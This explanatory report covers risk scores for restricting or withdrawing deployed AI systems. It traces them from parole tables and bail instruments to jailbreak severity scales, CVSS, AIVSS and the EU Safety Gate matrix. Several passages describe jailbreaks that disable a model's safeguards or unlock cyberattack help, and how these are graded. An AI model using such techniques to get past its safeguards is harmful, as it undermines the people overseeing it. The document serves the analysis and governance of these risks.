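# Risk scores for restricting or withdrawing deployed AI systems

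## Risk scores, thresholds and the errors they make

A deployed AI system is a model in use together with its safeguards, its tools and the rules on who may use it. When such a system shows signs of danger, its developer, its operator or a regulator can leave it in service, modify the model or its safeguards, or restrict who may use it, for what purposes or with which tools. They can also withdraw it, temporarily or permanently, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's AI risk framework, says that deployment should stop where severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until someone can manage the risks sufficiently. It does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable.

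A risk score can make the decision whether to restrict or withdraw an AI system less ad hoc. It combines graded evidence about the system into a number or a band, and a threshold is the score at or above which a stated action follows. No developer or regulator is known to use a validated risk score for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). A validated score is one that researchers have checked against outcomes in new cases. Anyone designing such a score has to borrow from fields with longer records, such as software security, aviation, product safety and above all criminal justice, where boards and courts have scored people for about a century.

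### From parole tables to bail scores

A structured risk instrument grades a fixed list of items by stated rules and produces a score or band. The earliest were developed for parole decisions in the United States. In 1923 the sociologist Hornell Hart proposed that parole boards score candidates on items that seemed to predict success, then calculate the rate of parole violation at each score. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist in Chicago, did this for Illinois in 1928.

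Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, describes Burgess's method. Burgess sorted the records of 3,000 parolees, drawn equally from three prisons, by 21 items such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality. A man earned one point for each item on which men in his category had violated parole less often than average. Burgess then counted violations at each score. His published table covers 1,000 men. Of the 68 men with 16 or more points, 1.5% violated parole, compared with 76% of the 25 men with two to four points. Between these groups, the rate rose with each step down in score. Historians have since examined the origins of such lists closely, and *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026) places Burgess's work within the history of eugenic criminology.

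Burgess also compared his tally with the forecasts of prison psychiatrists. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that one psychiatrist was right about 85% of the men he thought safe and 30% of the men he thought likely to violate, while a colleague was right about 80% and 51%. A cutoff of ten points on Burgess's tally was right about 86% and 51%, and it classified every man, whereas the psychiatrists left many undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, give a somewhat different account, in which three psychiatrists did slightly better than the tally at predicting success and markedly worse at predicting failure.

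In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether, in general, a formula or an expert forecasts better from the same data. He found about 20 studies, and by Grove and Meehl's later count the formula did at least as well as the expert in all of them. Grove and Meehl themselves reviewed 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. The formula clearly won in 64, the expert clearly won in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. A clear win meant a gap about as large as that between a 50% and a 60% hit rate. The expert had more information than the formula in most of the studies, which makes the result harder to explain away.

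Recht attributes the formula's advantage to the terms of the contest. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability *p* that a case with certain recorded features will end in harm, and pays a penalty of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if harm follows and 0 if it does not. If a share *q* of the cases with those features end in harm, the average penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The best forecast is therefore the rate of harm among similar cases. Past counts estimate that rate well as long as the future resembles the past, so an expert using the same data can at best match them. The argument applies only when there are few possible outcomes, the data are in a fixed format, and forecasters are judged by their average performance.

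That last condition is the contested one, because a board or regulator decides about one case at a time. Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in 2007 that the margin of error around a single person makes individual forecasts "virtually meaningless". Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, answer with an example from Grove and Meehl. A prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once, with a choice between a revolver holding one live round and a revolver holding five, would still care about the odds. This reply is sound when the odds are known, but for AI systems nobody has thousands of comparable cases with known outcomes from which to estimate them.

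Modern bail instruments have the same form as Burgess's but draw on far more cases. Four US states and many counties use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which was developed from records of about 750,000 cases in some 300 jurisdictions. According to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the support body that provides guidance on the PSA, the instrument uses nine factors covering age, criminal history, the current charge and past court appearance to estimate the risk of failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. Software converts the points into scores on two scales from 1 to 6 and a yes-or-no flag for violence.

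APPR attaches no recommendation to these scores. Each locality writes its own matrix linking scores to conditions of release, and the judge decides. In an example from Fresno County, a person with scores of 1 and 2 goes home on a promise to appear, while a person with scores of 5 and 6 gets supportive pretrial services. The choice of action is separate from the evidence for the score, so validating the score does not validate the matrix. Elsewhere, legislators have tied the score to the action by law. Skeem and Monahan note that Virginia's statute on sexually violent predators names both the instrument and the score a person must reach before commitment proceedings can continue.

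### Formula and professional judgement

Instruments differ in how much they leave to the assessor. Skeem and Monahan split an assessment into four steps: choosing the risk factors, grading them, combining the grades and producing the final estimate. An unaided clinician uses judgement for all four. An actuarial instrument combines its items with a formula and leaves the assessor no discretion. Their example is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), whose developers fix every step and call for the "replacement of existing practice with actuarial methods".

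Structured professional judgement fixes only which factors an assessor considers and how the assessor grades them. Its best-known instrument, the HCR-20, lists 20 risk factors for violence: ten about a person's history, five about their present clinical state and five about their future circumstances. The assessor grades each factor as absent, partly present or present. Simon Fraser University's *HCR-20 (Version 3)* explains that in the current version the assessor also weighs how relevant each factor is to the person. The assessor then gives a final rating of low, moderate or high risk. Adding up the items does not determine that rating, because the developers held that a single factor can be enough to make someone high risk.

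The argument for leaving room for judgement goes back to an example of Meehl's. An actuarial table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Actuarial tables leave out such facts because they are rare. For an AI system, the missing fact might be a new method of attack that no item covers. Meehl accepted that experts can spot such exceptions, but he asked for their track record when they claimed to have done so. Developers of some instruments therefore combine the items by formula and advise a professional review afterwards. The reviewer can then override the score, which means departing from what it prescribes. Skeem and Monahan warn that clinicians may see such exceptions too often, and that researchers know little about how often or why clinicians alter a score.

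The two approaches predict about equally well. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a harmful case scores higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) pooled independent studies of patients after discharge and found an AUC of 0.69 for both the VRAG and the second version of the HCR-20. Skeem and Monahan describe an earlier meta-analysis of nine instruments that found values between 0.65 and 0.71. In one experiment, researchers made new instruments by drawing items at random from four existing ones, and these predicted offences as well as the originals.

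This tie is weaker evidence for professional judgement than it looks. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* covers 191 studies of the tool's second version, but 176 of them relied on total item scores, which is not how an assessor should use the tool. *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* did examine the final ratings, for 100 patients, and found acceptable but not close agreement between assessors (a weighted kappa of 0.61, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

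For AI systems, the choice depends partly on what designers can do without a record of outcomes. They can already fix a list of items and rules for grading them. Weighting the items should not be a major obstacle. Schuessler reports a 1931 study of 1,192 Minnesota cases in which weighted and unweighted scores put parolees in nearly the same order. But without a record of outcomes, designers cannot state the rate of harm that goes with each score, which is what made Burgess's table useful to a parole board.

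The choice of items also depends on how the decision-maker wants to use the result. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment* describes a shift from instruments built on fixed facts, such as past convictions, to instruments that add factors a person can change. Skeem and Monahan point out that a parole board can tell an inmate to learn a trade but cannot tell him to undo an old assault. Similarly, if an AI system's risk score counted only past incidents, no repair could lower it.

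### Four outcomes and how to count them

Once a threshold is set, every assessment has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a system that scores as dangerous and would have caused the harm being assessed. A false positive is a system that scores as dangerous and is restricted or withdrawn, although it would not have caused that harm. A false negative is a system that scores as acceptable, stays in service and causes the harm. A true negative is a system that scores as acceptable and does not cause it.

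Take an invented population of 1,000 deployed systems, of which 20 would cause serious harm if nobody intervened. An instrument sorts them as follows.

| | Would cause serious harm | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as dangerous | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful systems that the instrument flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless systems that it does not flag, here 882 of 980, or 90%. The base rate is the share of all systems that would cause the harm if nothing were done, here 2%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged systems that would cause the harm, here 16 of 114, or 14%.

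So an instrument that sounds accurate is wrong about six of every seven systems it flags. This happens because the base rate is low. Harmless systems outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so the tenth of them that are wrongly flagged outnumber the harmful systems that are correctly flagged. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and base rate *b*, the positive predictive value is *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)). If 200 of the 1,000 systems were harmful, about 67% of the same instrument's flags would be correct. If only two were harmful, fewer than 2% would be. Meehl and Rosen (1955) discussed this problem for psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*.

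Because the base rate is low, declaring all 1,000 systems safe would produce only 20 errors, compared with 102 for the instrument. Schuessler treats it as almost axiomatic that a prediction table should beat such a blanket forecast, but reports that 22 published parole tables cut errors by only 16% on average. This comparison counts all errors equally. The instrument may still be the better choice if missing a harmful system is much worse than restricting a harmless one. A flag can also be useful when only 14% of flagged systems are harmful, seven times the base rate, if it leads to a closer look. *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures* describes this approach at Corrections Victoria, the Australian state's prison service, where a score of 8 out of 20 on the historical part of the HCR-20 leads to a full assessment for women convicted of serious violence.

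Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The table gives invented but plausible figures for the same 1,000 systems.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful systems flagged | Harmful systems missed | Harmless systems flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 70% | 19 | 1 | 294 | 6% |
| Original | 80% | 90% | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Higher | 50% | 99% | 10 | 10 | 10 | about 50% |

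Lowering the threshold catches three more harmful systems but burdens 196 more harmless ones, while raising it spares 88 harmless systems but misses six more harmful ones. Burgess's real figures show the same trade-off. If a board had refused parole to every man with fewer than ten points, it would have held 397 men, of whom 51% went on to violate parole. Those men made up 71% of all violators. If it had refused parole only to men with fewer than seven points, it would have held 110 men, of whom 69% went on to violate, but they made up only 27% of all violators.

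The AUC covers every possible threshold, so it measures how well an instrument ranks cases but doesn't show where to set the threshold. The three rows of invented figures correspond to an AUC of roughly 0.92. Real instruments have much lower AUCs. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) found values from 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 people. Burgess's table has an AUC of about 0.79, but this is calculated on the same men whose records he used to build it, and Fazel and colleagues caution that such samples overstate performance. If a score for AI systems did no better than the sentencing tools at the same base rate, fewer than 14% of its flags would be correct at a comparable sensitivity.

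An instrument is well calibrated if predicted and observed rates of harm agree at each score. Among cases with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, about one in ten should end in harm. An instrument can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated, as *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* explains for risk scores in heart surgery. Poor calibration makes a rule such as "withdraw above a 5% risk" take effect at the wrong level of risk. Researchers rarely check calibration, and only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed reported it. Both studies concerned the Static-99, an instrument for sexual offenders, and in one of them it predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were. Calibration also worsens over time. Schuessler describes how the Illinois table of 1938 overstated violations among men paroled in 1939 and 1940 by about 13 percent on average, because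 violation rates had fallen at every score. Lloyd Ohlin, another sociologist, corrected the table by updating it with each year's results.

None of these measures shows how errors are distributed across groups. Two groups can have very different false positive rates under the same threshold. This was the central issue in the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool used in American courts.

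### What the score describes

All these measures depend on a clear definition of what is being assessed and which harm counts. Both are fairly obvious for a person on parole, but assessors of AI score at least three different things.

Some risk scores measure the severity of a flaw, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. These scores reflect factors such as how easily others can repeat the flaw and what it lets them obtain. Other scores measure a model's capabilities, such as whether it can find and exploit weaknesses in software, which assessors usually grade in tests before or apart from ordinary use. The broadest scores cover the whole system in its setting, including its safeguards, tools, users and whatever it has power over.

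The same jailbreak can pose different risks in two products built on the same model. The risk of serious harm is far greater if the product can run code on a hospital's network than if it answers questions about a shop's opening hours. Even a very capable model may pose little risk if only a few vetted staff can use it. NIST notes that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation, and that a company deploying a model may face risks its developer did not see.

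A score for one of these objects is therefore not a score for another, even when both run from 1 to 10, because the harmful events differ and so do the populations that supply the base rates. A jailbreak that nobody exploits is a false positive for a score meant to predict exploitation, whatever else the system does. APPR (2022) requires a similar separation within a single instrument, the PSA. Courts must report its three scores side by side and may not combine them, even though all three describe the same person. For AI, the separation also affects the remedy. Blocking a jailbreak fixes that flaw but leaves the model's capabilities unchanged, and an operator deciding whether to return the system to service needs an assessment of the system as it now stands.

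## How risk scores for AI systems are built

The designer of a risk score has to choose the items, the rules for grading and combining them, the cut-offs between risk bands, and how far an assessor may override the result. Burgess could check such choices against parole records, but designers of scores for AI systems have no comparable records and have to justify their choices by argument.

### Anthropic's jailbreak scale

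In July 2026, after a dispute about one jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale covers jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic intends it to give developers and governments consistent terms for discussing them. Quartz (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on it with Anthropic. An assessor grades a jailbreak on four axes to determine its level, which ranges from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical).

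Capability gain is how far a successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit frameworks. A jailbreak gets the top grade, 4, if it produces expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts, and if misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the grade. If a model lists 20 supposed flaws and only one is real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick it out.

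Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability gets 0.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to run an attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public technique gets the highest score for discoverability, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0. Anthropic considers expertise in cyberattacks under capability gain and expertise in handling language models under ease of weaponization, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other.

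The assessor adds the four grades, and the total determines a provisional level. However, if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or public it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection (slipping commands into a database query), of the kind common in tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

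The assessor may then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: an output that is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely deployed software; a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon; and a jailbreak that becomes materially worse when combined with other open findings. The scale therefore falls between an actuarial instrument and structured professional judgement, because the formula sets the minimum level and the assessor decides whether to go above it.

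An override that only raises the level can correct scores that are too low but not scores that are too high, so it can add false positives but never remove them. Meehl's broken-leg case would need a downward correction, because the table put the professor's chance of going to the cinema too high. Allowing only upward changes is defensible if missing a critical jailbreak does far more harm than overreacting to a minor one. It also stops a developer from lowering a high score for its own model after the grades are added up. But the developer still has discretion when it grades the axes, and the grade for capability gain matters most because a zero there cancels the other grades. The draft is unclear about whether an assessor can raise a jailbreak above CJS-0 once scoring has stopped.

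### When other tools catch up

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In every version of this hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. Two versions are set in December 2021, and no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, so the jailbreak is serious. Another version is set in the present, when every scanner detects the flaw, so capability gain is zero and the jailbreak falls to CJS-0.

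A score is meant to reflect the harm a jailbreak adds, because withdrawing a system does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic applies the same idea to Fable 5's classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. It wants them to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. It does not want to block the model from finding flaws that many models can already find, because defenders also need to find them.

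With a moving baseline, someone has to decide which tools count as available, and the developer has an interest in a long list because it can make the measured capability gain smaller. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter article, reports that Anthropic's tests showed several less capable models could reproduce the behaviour behind Fable 5's suspension. If so, that jailbreak would score low for capability gain on Anthropic's own scale. A regulator using a shorter list could reach a much higher level from the same evidence.

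The baseline also misses harms that several systems cause together. Suppose that five developers release equally capable models and someone jailbreaks all five. Each model adds no capability beyond what the other four provide, so each jailbreak is CJS-0. Yet restricting all five would take the capability away from attackers. Marginal gain is a reasonable measure for deciding about one system, but a regulator with authority over all five would also need to assess them as a group.

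A CJS level should be reported with a date because it can change over time. It can rise if a confidential technique leaks. It can also fall because competitors release better models, so a lower score does not show that the developer has repaired anything.

### The Forum's framework and the missing link to action

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Its four components are capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery (Kumari, *Explained*). These correspond closely to Anthropic's axes, and the baseline also changes in this framework. An assessor grades each component from 0 to 3 and adds severity and likelihood to reach a rating between low and critical (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across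 capability gains, scope, and how easy*).

Anthropic's draft and the Forum's framework differ mainly in the weight they give to capability gain. In Anthropic's draft, a zero for capability gain stops the scoring, but any higher grade is just one term in a sum. In the Forum's framework, the grade sets a floor and a ceiling for the final rating, so a trivial jailbreak can't get the top rating merely because it is easy to use and widely known, and a very dangerous one can't get a low one because few people have found it yet. The Forum has invited comments until 21 December 2026 and intends to test the framework against different jailbreaks, so its ratings are not yet a reliable basis for decisions about access.

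Neither scheme specifies what should happen at a given level. Kumari describes the Forum's purpose as ranking jailbreaks so that organisations can decide which to fix first. Anthropic presents its scale as a common vocabulary and attaches no response to any level, not even CJS-4. The PSA's developers similarly leave each locality to link scores to conditions of release. Localities write matrices to do this, but nobody has yet adopted one for jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes capability thresholds that trigger extra scrutiny or safeguards, but these concern what a model can do, not how badly a safeguard has failed.

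A proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, does make the connection. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends that the US government judge each jailbreak on four axes:

- universality, from a single prompt to many prompts across several domains
- depth, from a single exchange to a long task that the model carries out as an agent
- unlocks, meaning how dangerous the material is and whether people could get it elsewhere
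- diffusion, from one sophisticated team to a prompt that anyone can copy.

Neither Anthropic nor the Forum has a separate axis for depth, although a jailbreak that keeps working through a long agentic task could do more damage than one that produces a single answer. CNAS lists four responses of increasing strength: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with a verified identity, and cutting off public access. It gives no grades, no rule for combining the axes and no cut-offs, so two officials who agreed on all four axes could still disagree about whether to patch a system or withdraw it.

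### How CVSS turns words into a number

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Designers must make many assumptions to convert verbal grades into a decimal score, as CVSS version 3.1, published in 2019, shows.

The assessor answers eight questions about a flaw. Four concern how hard it is to exploit: whether an attacker can reach it over the internet or needs physical access, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a user has to act first. Three concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each graded none, low or high. The last question, called scope, is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

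Each answer has a fixed numerical value. High damage is 0.56, low damage 0.22 and no damage 0. If *C*, *I* and *A* are the values for the three kinds of damage, and the damage stays within the component, then

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)].

Each of the four answers about exploitation also has a value, and exploitability is the product of these values multiplied by 8.22. The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If there is no impact, the score is 0.

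A flaw is rated critical if anyone can exploit it over the internet, with low complexity, no privileges and no help from a user, and it causes high damage of all three kinds. Its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87, and its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The total, 9.76, rounds up to 9.8, and the critical band starts at 9.0. If the attacker needs physical access instead, the access value falls from 0.85 to 0.20, and the same damage scores 6.8, which is medium. Log4Shell also spreads beyond the vulnerable component, so it scores the full 10. Its base score has stayed at 10 since 2021 because the base score describes the flaw and leaves out what attackers could already do by other means.

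The designers of CVSS chose the constants in its formula so that the results would fit expert opinion about particular flaws. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2018), of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, argued in *Towards Improving CVSS* that nobody had justified the formula, either formally or with data. Version 4.0, released in 2023, largely abandons the old arithmetic. Its designers sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, had experts compare the groups by severity, and assigned scores, still written as decimals, based on the resulting ranking.

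Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a more radical alternative from the same institute, replaces the numerical score with a decision tree. An assessor answers a few questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw and whether they can automate the attack, and each path through the tree ends in an action. Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with SSVC. One reason was that severity scores don't account for whether the affected system is exposed or what it does for its owner.

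A decision tree avoids adding unlike things, but someone has to decide where every path leads. A tree using the Forum's four components, each with four grades, would have 256 paths. Designers can only make a tree manageable by using fewer questions or coarser answers, so they lose some of the detail that a sum can include.

### Scores for whole systems

A jailbreak score does not describe the product in which the jailbreak works. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique alone. Several instruments are meant to include the product and the consequences in the score.

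OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, describes version 0.8 as covering flaws such as data poisoning and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks, with an initial focus on AI agents. In the earlier version 0.5, an assessor starts with a CVSS score for the flaw, then grades the system on ten features that can amplify the damage, including autonomy, use of tools, memory and the ability to modify itself. Each feature gets 0, 0.5 or 1, so the total runs from 0 to 10, as the CVSS score does. The formula averages the two numbers and multiplies the result by a factor for how far attackers have developed a working attack.

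With averaging, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 comes out at 4.9 at most in a system with none of the ten features. The flaw may still give an attacker full control of a server, and the system's lack of autonomy does not halve that damage. If the features amplify harm, they should raise the score when present and leave it unchanged when absent. The choice between averaging and increasing the score can move a case by a whole band.

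The Canadian government attaches duties to the results of its Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Federal departments must complete the assessment before they put an automated decision system into service, and must update it when the system's function or scope changes. The questionnaire has roughly a hundred questions about the project, the algorithm, the data, the decisions and the people affected. The raw impact score is the department's total points on the risk questions, as a percentage of the maximum. A second set of questions covers mitigation, such as consultation and safeguards for data quality. The assessment deducts 15% from the raw impact score only if the department gets at least 80% of the available mitigation points.

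The result falls into one of four levels: up to 25%, 26 to 50%, 51 to 75%, and 76 to 100%. A system with a raw score of 58% is in Level III, and full credit for mitigation brings it down to Level II. The duties increase with the level. At Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision, and a Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration. The score therefore affects how a system is restricted, although it mostly reflects what a department says about the system before anyone has used it.

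The cap on the deduction is sensible, since it lets a department lower the system by one level at most, however many precautions it lists. The sum is less convincing because it covers many kinds of risk, so a system that is extremely dangerous in one respect and ordinary in the others can end up with a moderate percentage. The assessment has no equivalent of the Forum's floor, under which a single grave answer would set a minimum level.

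The European Union's Safety Gate, the rapid alert system for dangerous consumer products, uses a matrix instead of a sum. The EU's product safety rules require assessors to consider a product's learning and predictive functions, so the same method can apply to a consumer product with AI in it. The assessor describes how the product could injure someone, breaks that scenario into steps, estimates the probability of each step and multiplies the probabilities. Severity has four levels, from an injury that needs only basic treatment (1) to death or a serious permanent disability (4). The Commission's 2019 guidelines combine probability and severity as follows.

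| Probability over the product's life | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1 in 100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
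| Above 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

For example, a voice assistant that controls a gas heater might have a 1 in 10 chance of misunderstanding a command at some point in its life, a 1 in 50 chance that this leaves the heater running in a closed room, and a 1 in 10 chance that someone in the room then suffers poisoning. The combined probability is 1 in 5,000. At that probability, the risk is serious if the poisoning is fatal and high if the victim survives after a long hospital stay (severity 3). A product may have many such scenarios, and the worst result normally becomes its rating. Under the guidelines, assessors should also repeat the calculation with other plausible values. If the chance of poisoning were 1 in 100, the combined probability would be 1 in 50,000 and the fatal case would drop from serious to high.

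Under EU law, national authorities must ensure that a product presenting a "serious" risk leaves the market if no other effective means can remove the danger. Of all these instruments, the Safety Gate matrix comes closest to a rule for withdrawal. It works best for products such as heaters and toys, whose failures recur at fairly stable rates. But the chance that someone will jailbreak an AI system depends on how hard people try, and they may try harder once they hear that a jailbreak works.

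*CORTEX* (2025), an academic proposal by Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, goes furthest in combining methods. It sorts more than 1,200 reported incidents into 29 groups of technical vulnerability and scores each group by likelihood and impact. It then adjusts the result for regulation, technical exposure and the setting in which the system operates, and uses simulations to estimate how uncertain the total is. This is more informative than a single number, but an incident database contains only systems that went wrong. Without a count of comparable systems that caused no trouble, it cannot supply a base rate. If the likelihoods are guessed instead, the simulations show only the range of results that follows from those guesses.

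Some scores also rate the people who use AI systems. Anthropic has developed ARiES to score accounts that misuse its models. The score combines the actor's threat profile, worth up to 35 points, with the model's contribution to the requested harm and the observed or potential impact. A high score may be a reason to block an account, but it does not show that the system needs restricting for everyone else.

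### What the addition assumes

Most of these instruments use ordinal grades, which rank cases but do not measure how far apart they are. A capability gain graded 3 is worse than one graded 2, but the step from 2 to 3 may be larger or smaller than the step from 0 to 1, or than a one-point step in discoverability. Adding the grades treats all these steps as equal.

Relabelling the grades can change the ranking. Suppose one jailbreak gets 3 for capability gain and 0 for scope, and another gets 2 for both. The sums are 3 and 4, so the second ranks higher. If the top grade is labelled 5 instead of 3, the order of jailbreaks on each component stays the same, but the sums become 5 and 4. The first jailbreak now ranks higher, although neither jailbreak has changed. The ranking is safe from relabelling only when one jailbreak is at least as bad as the other on every component.

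A sum can also give very different cases the same score. With the Forum's four components, 44 of the 256 possible combinations of grades add up to 6. They include a jailbreak with the highest gain and scope that is very hard to find and use, and a public one that takes no effort to use but unlocks nothing. The Forum uses a floor and a ceiling to separate such cases, which the sum alone cannot do.

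Anthropic makes a stronger claim for its levels. It intends them to be exponential, so that each is several times more serious than the one below. A sum can have this property, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities. Suppose that expected harm is the product of four factors, one for each axis, and that each additional point on any axis multiplies the harm by the same number *k*. If the grades are *g*, *b*, *e* and *d*, and *H*₀ is the harm when all of them are at their lowest, then

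harm = *H*₀ × *k*^(*g* + *b* + *e* + *d*).

The sum of the grades is then the base-*k* logarithm of the harm divided by *H*₀. If each level covers the same number of points, moving up one level always multiplies the harm by the same factor.

The formula also needs a separate rule for zero capability gain, because zero harm has no logarithm. If the score were only a sum, a jailbreak that adds no capability would still get points for being broad, easy and public, so Anthropic has to stop the scoring before those points are added.

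But the formula holds only if a point multiplies harm by the same amount on every axis. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", but for now this is an intention, because nobody has measured those multiples for jailbreaks. Suppose that a point of capability gain multiplies harm by ten and a point on any other axis doubles it. A jailbreak with 3 for gain, 1 for ease and 0 for the rest is 2,000 times as harmful as the minimum, while a jailbreak with 1 on every axis is 80 times as harmful. Both add up to 4, but the first is 25 times as harmful as the second.

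The axes may also overlap. A one-line prompt is easy to use, stumble upon and pass on, so the same property can earn it points for both ease of weaponization and discoverability. The Safety Gate method addresses this by having the assessor estimate the probability of each step given that the previous one has happened, but a sum of separate grades has no such correction.

One way to avoid ordinal grades is to measure something. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, builds a score from four proportions. They are the share of vendors affected (*V*), the share of models affected (*M*), the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt the technique (*R*), and the average fidelity of the output (*F*):

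score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*).

Under 0DIN's formula, a jailbreak technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. The difference between 60% and 80% of vendors has a definite meaning, unlike the difference between grades 2 and 3. But the weights are still a matter of judgement, and because the formula is a sum, one strength can still make up for a fatal weakness. A technique that reached every vendor, model and subject would score 7 even if its output had zero fidelity. The formula also has no term for how dangerous the output is. 0DIN measures how widely and reliably a jailbreak works, which is easier to measure than harm and may be a poor guide to it.

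### Cox's objections to risk matrices

A matrix such as Safety Gate's has no explicit sum, but it still weighs severity against probability. Between severity levels 2 and 4, one more level has the same effect as a tenfold increase in probability. The risk of an injury is rated serious above a probability of 1 in 100 at level 2, 1 in 1,000 at level 3 and 1 in 10,000 at level 4. The matrix in effect adds the logarithms of severity and probability, with each severity level fixed at a multiple of ten. Its advantage over a jailbreak scale is that anyone can read off that multiple and dispute it.

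The risk analyst Tony Cox wrote the best-known critique of risk matrices, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten, because its cells are too coarse. In the Safety Gate matrix, for example, a fatal accident with a probability of 1 in 9,000 gets the same rating as one that is more likely than not, while one with a probability of 1 in 11,000 gets a lower rating.

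Cox also showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. A simple matrix might divide both probability and damage, each measured from 0 to 1, at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are under 0.5, high if both are over it, and medium otherwise. A risk with probability and damage both at 0.49 has an expected loss of 0.24 and rates low. A risk with a probability of 0.51 and damage of 0.10 has an expected loss of only 0.05 but rates medium.

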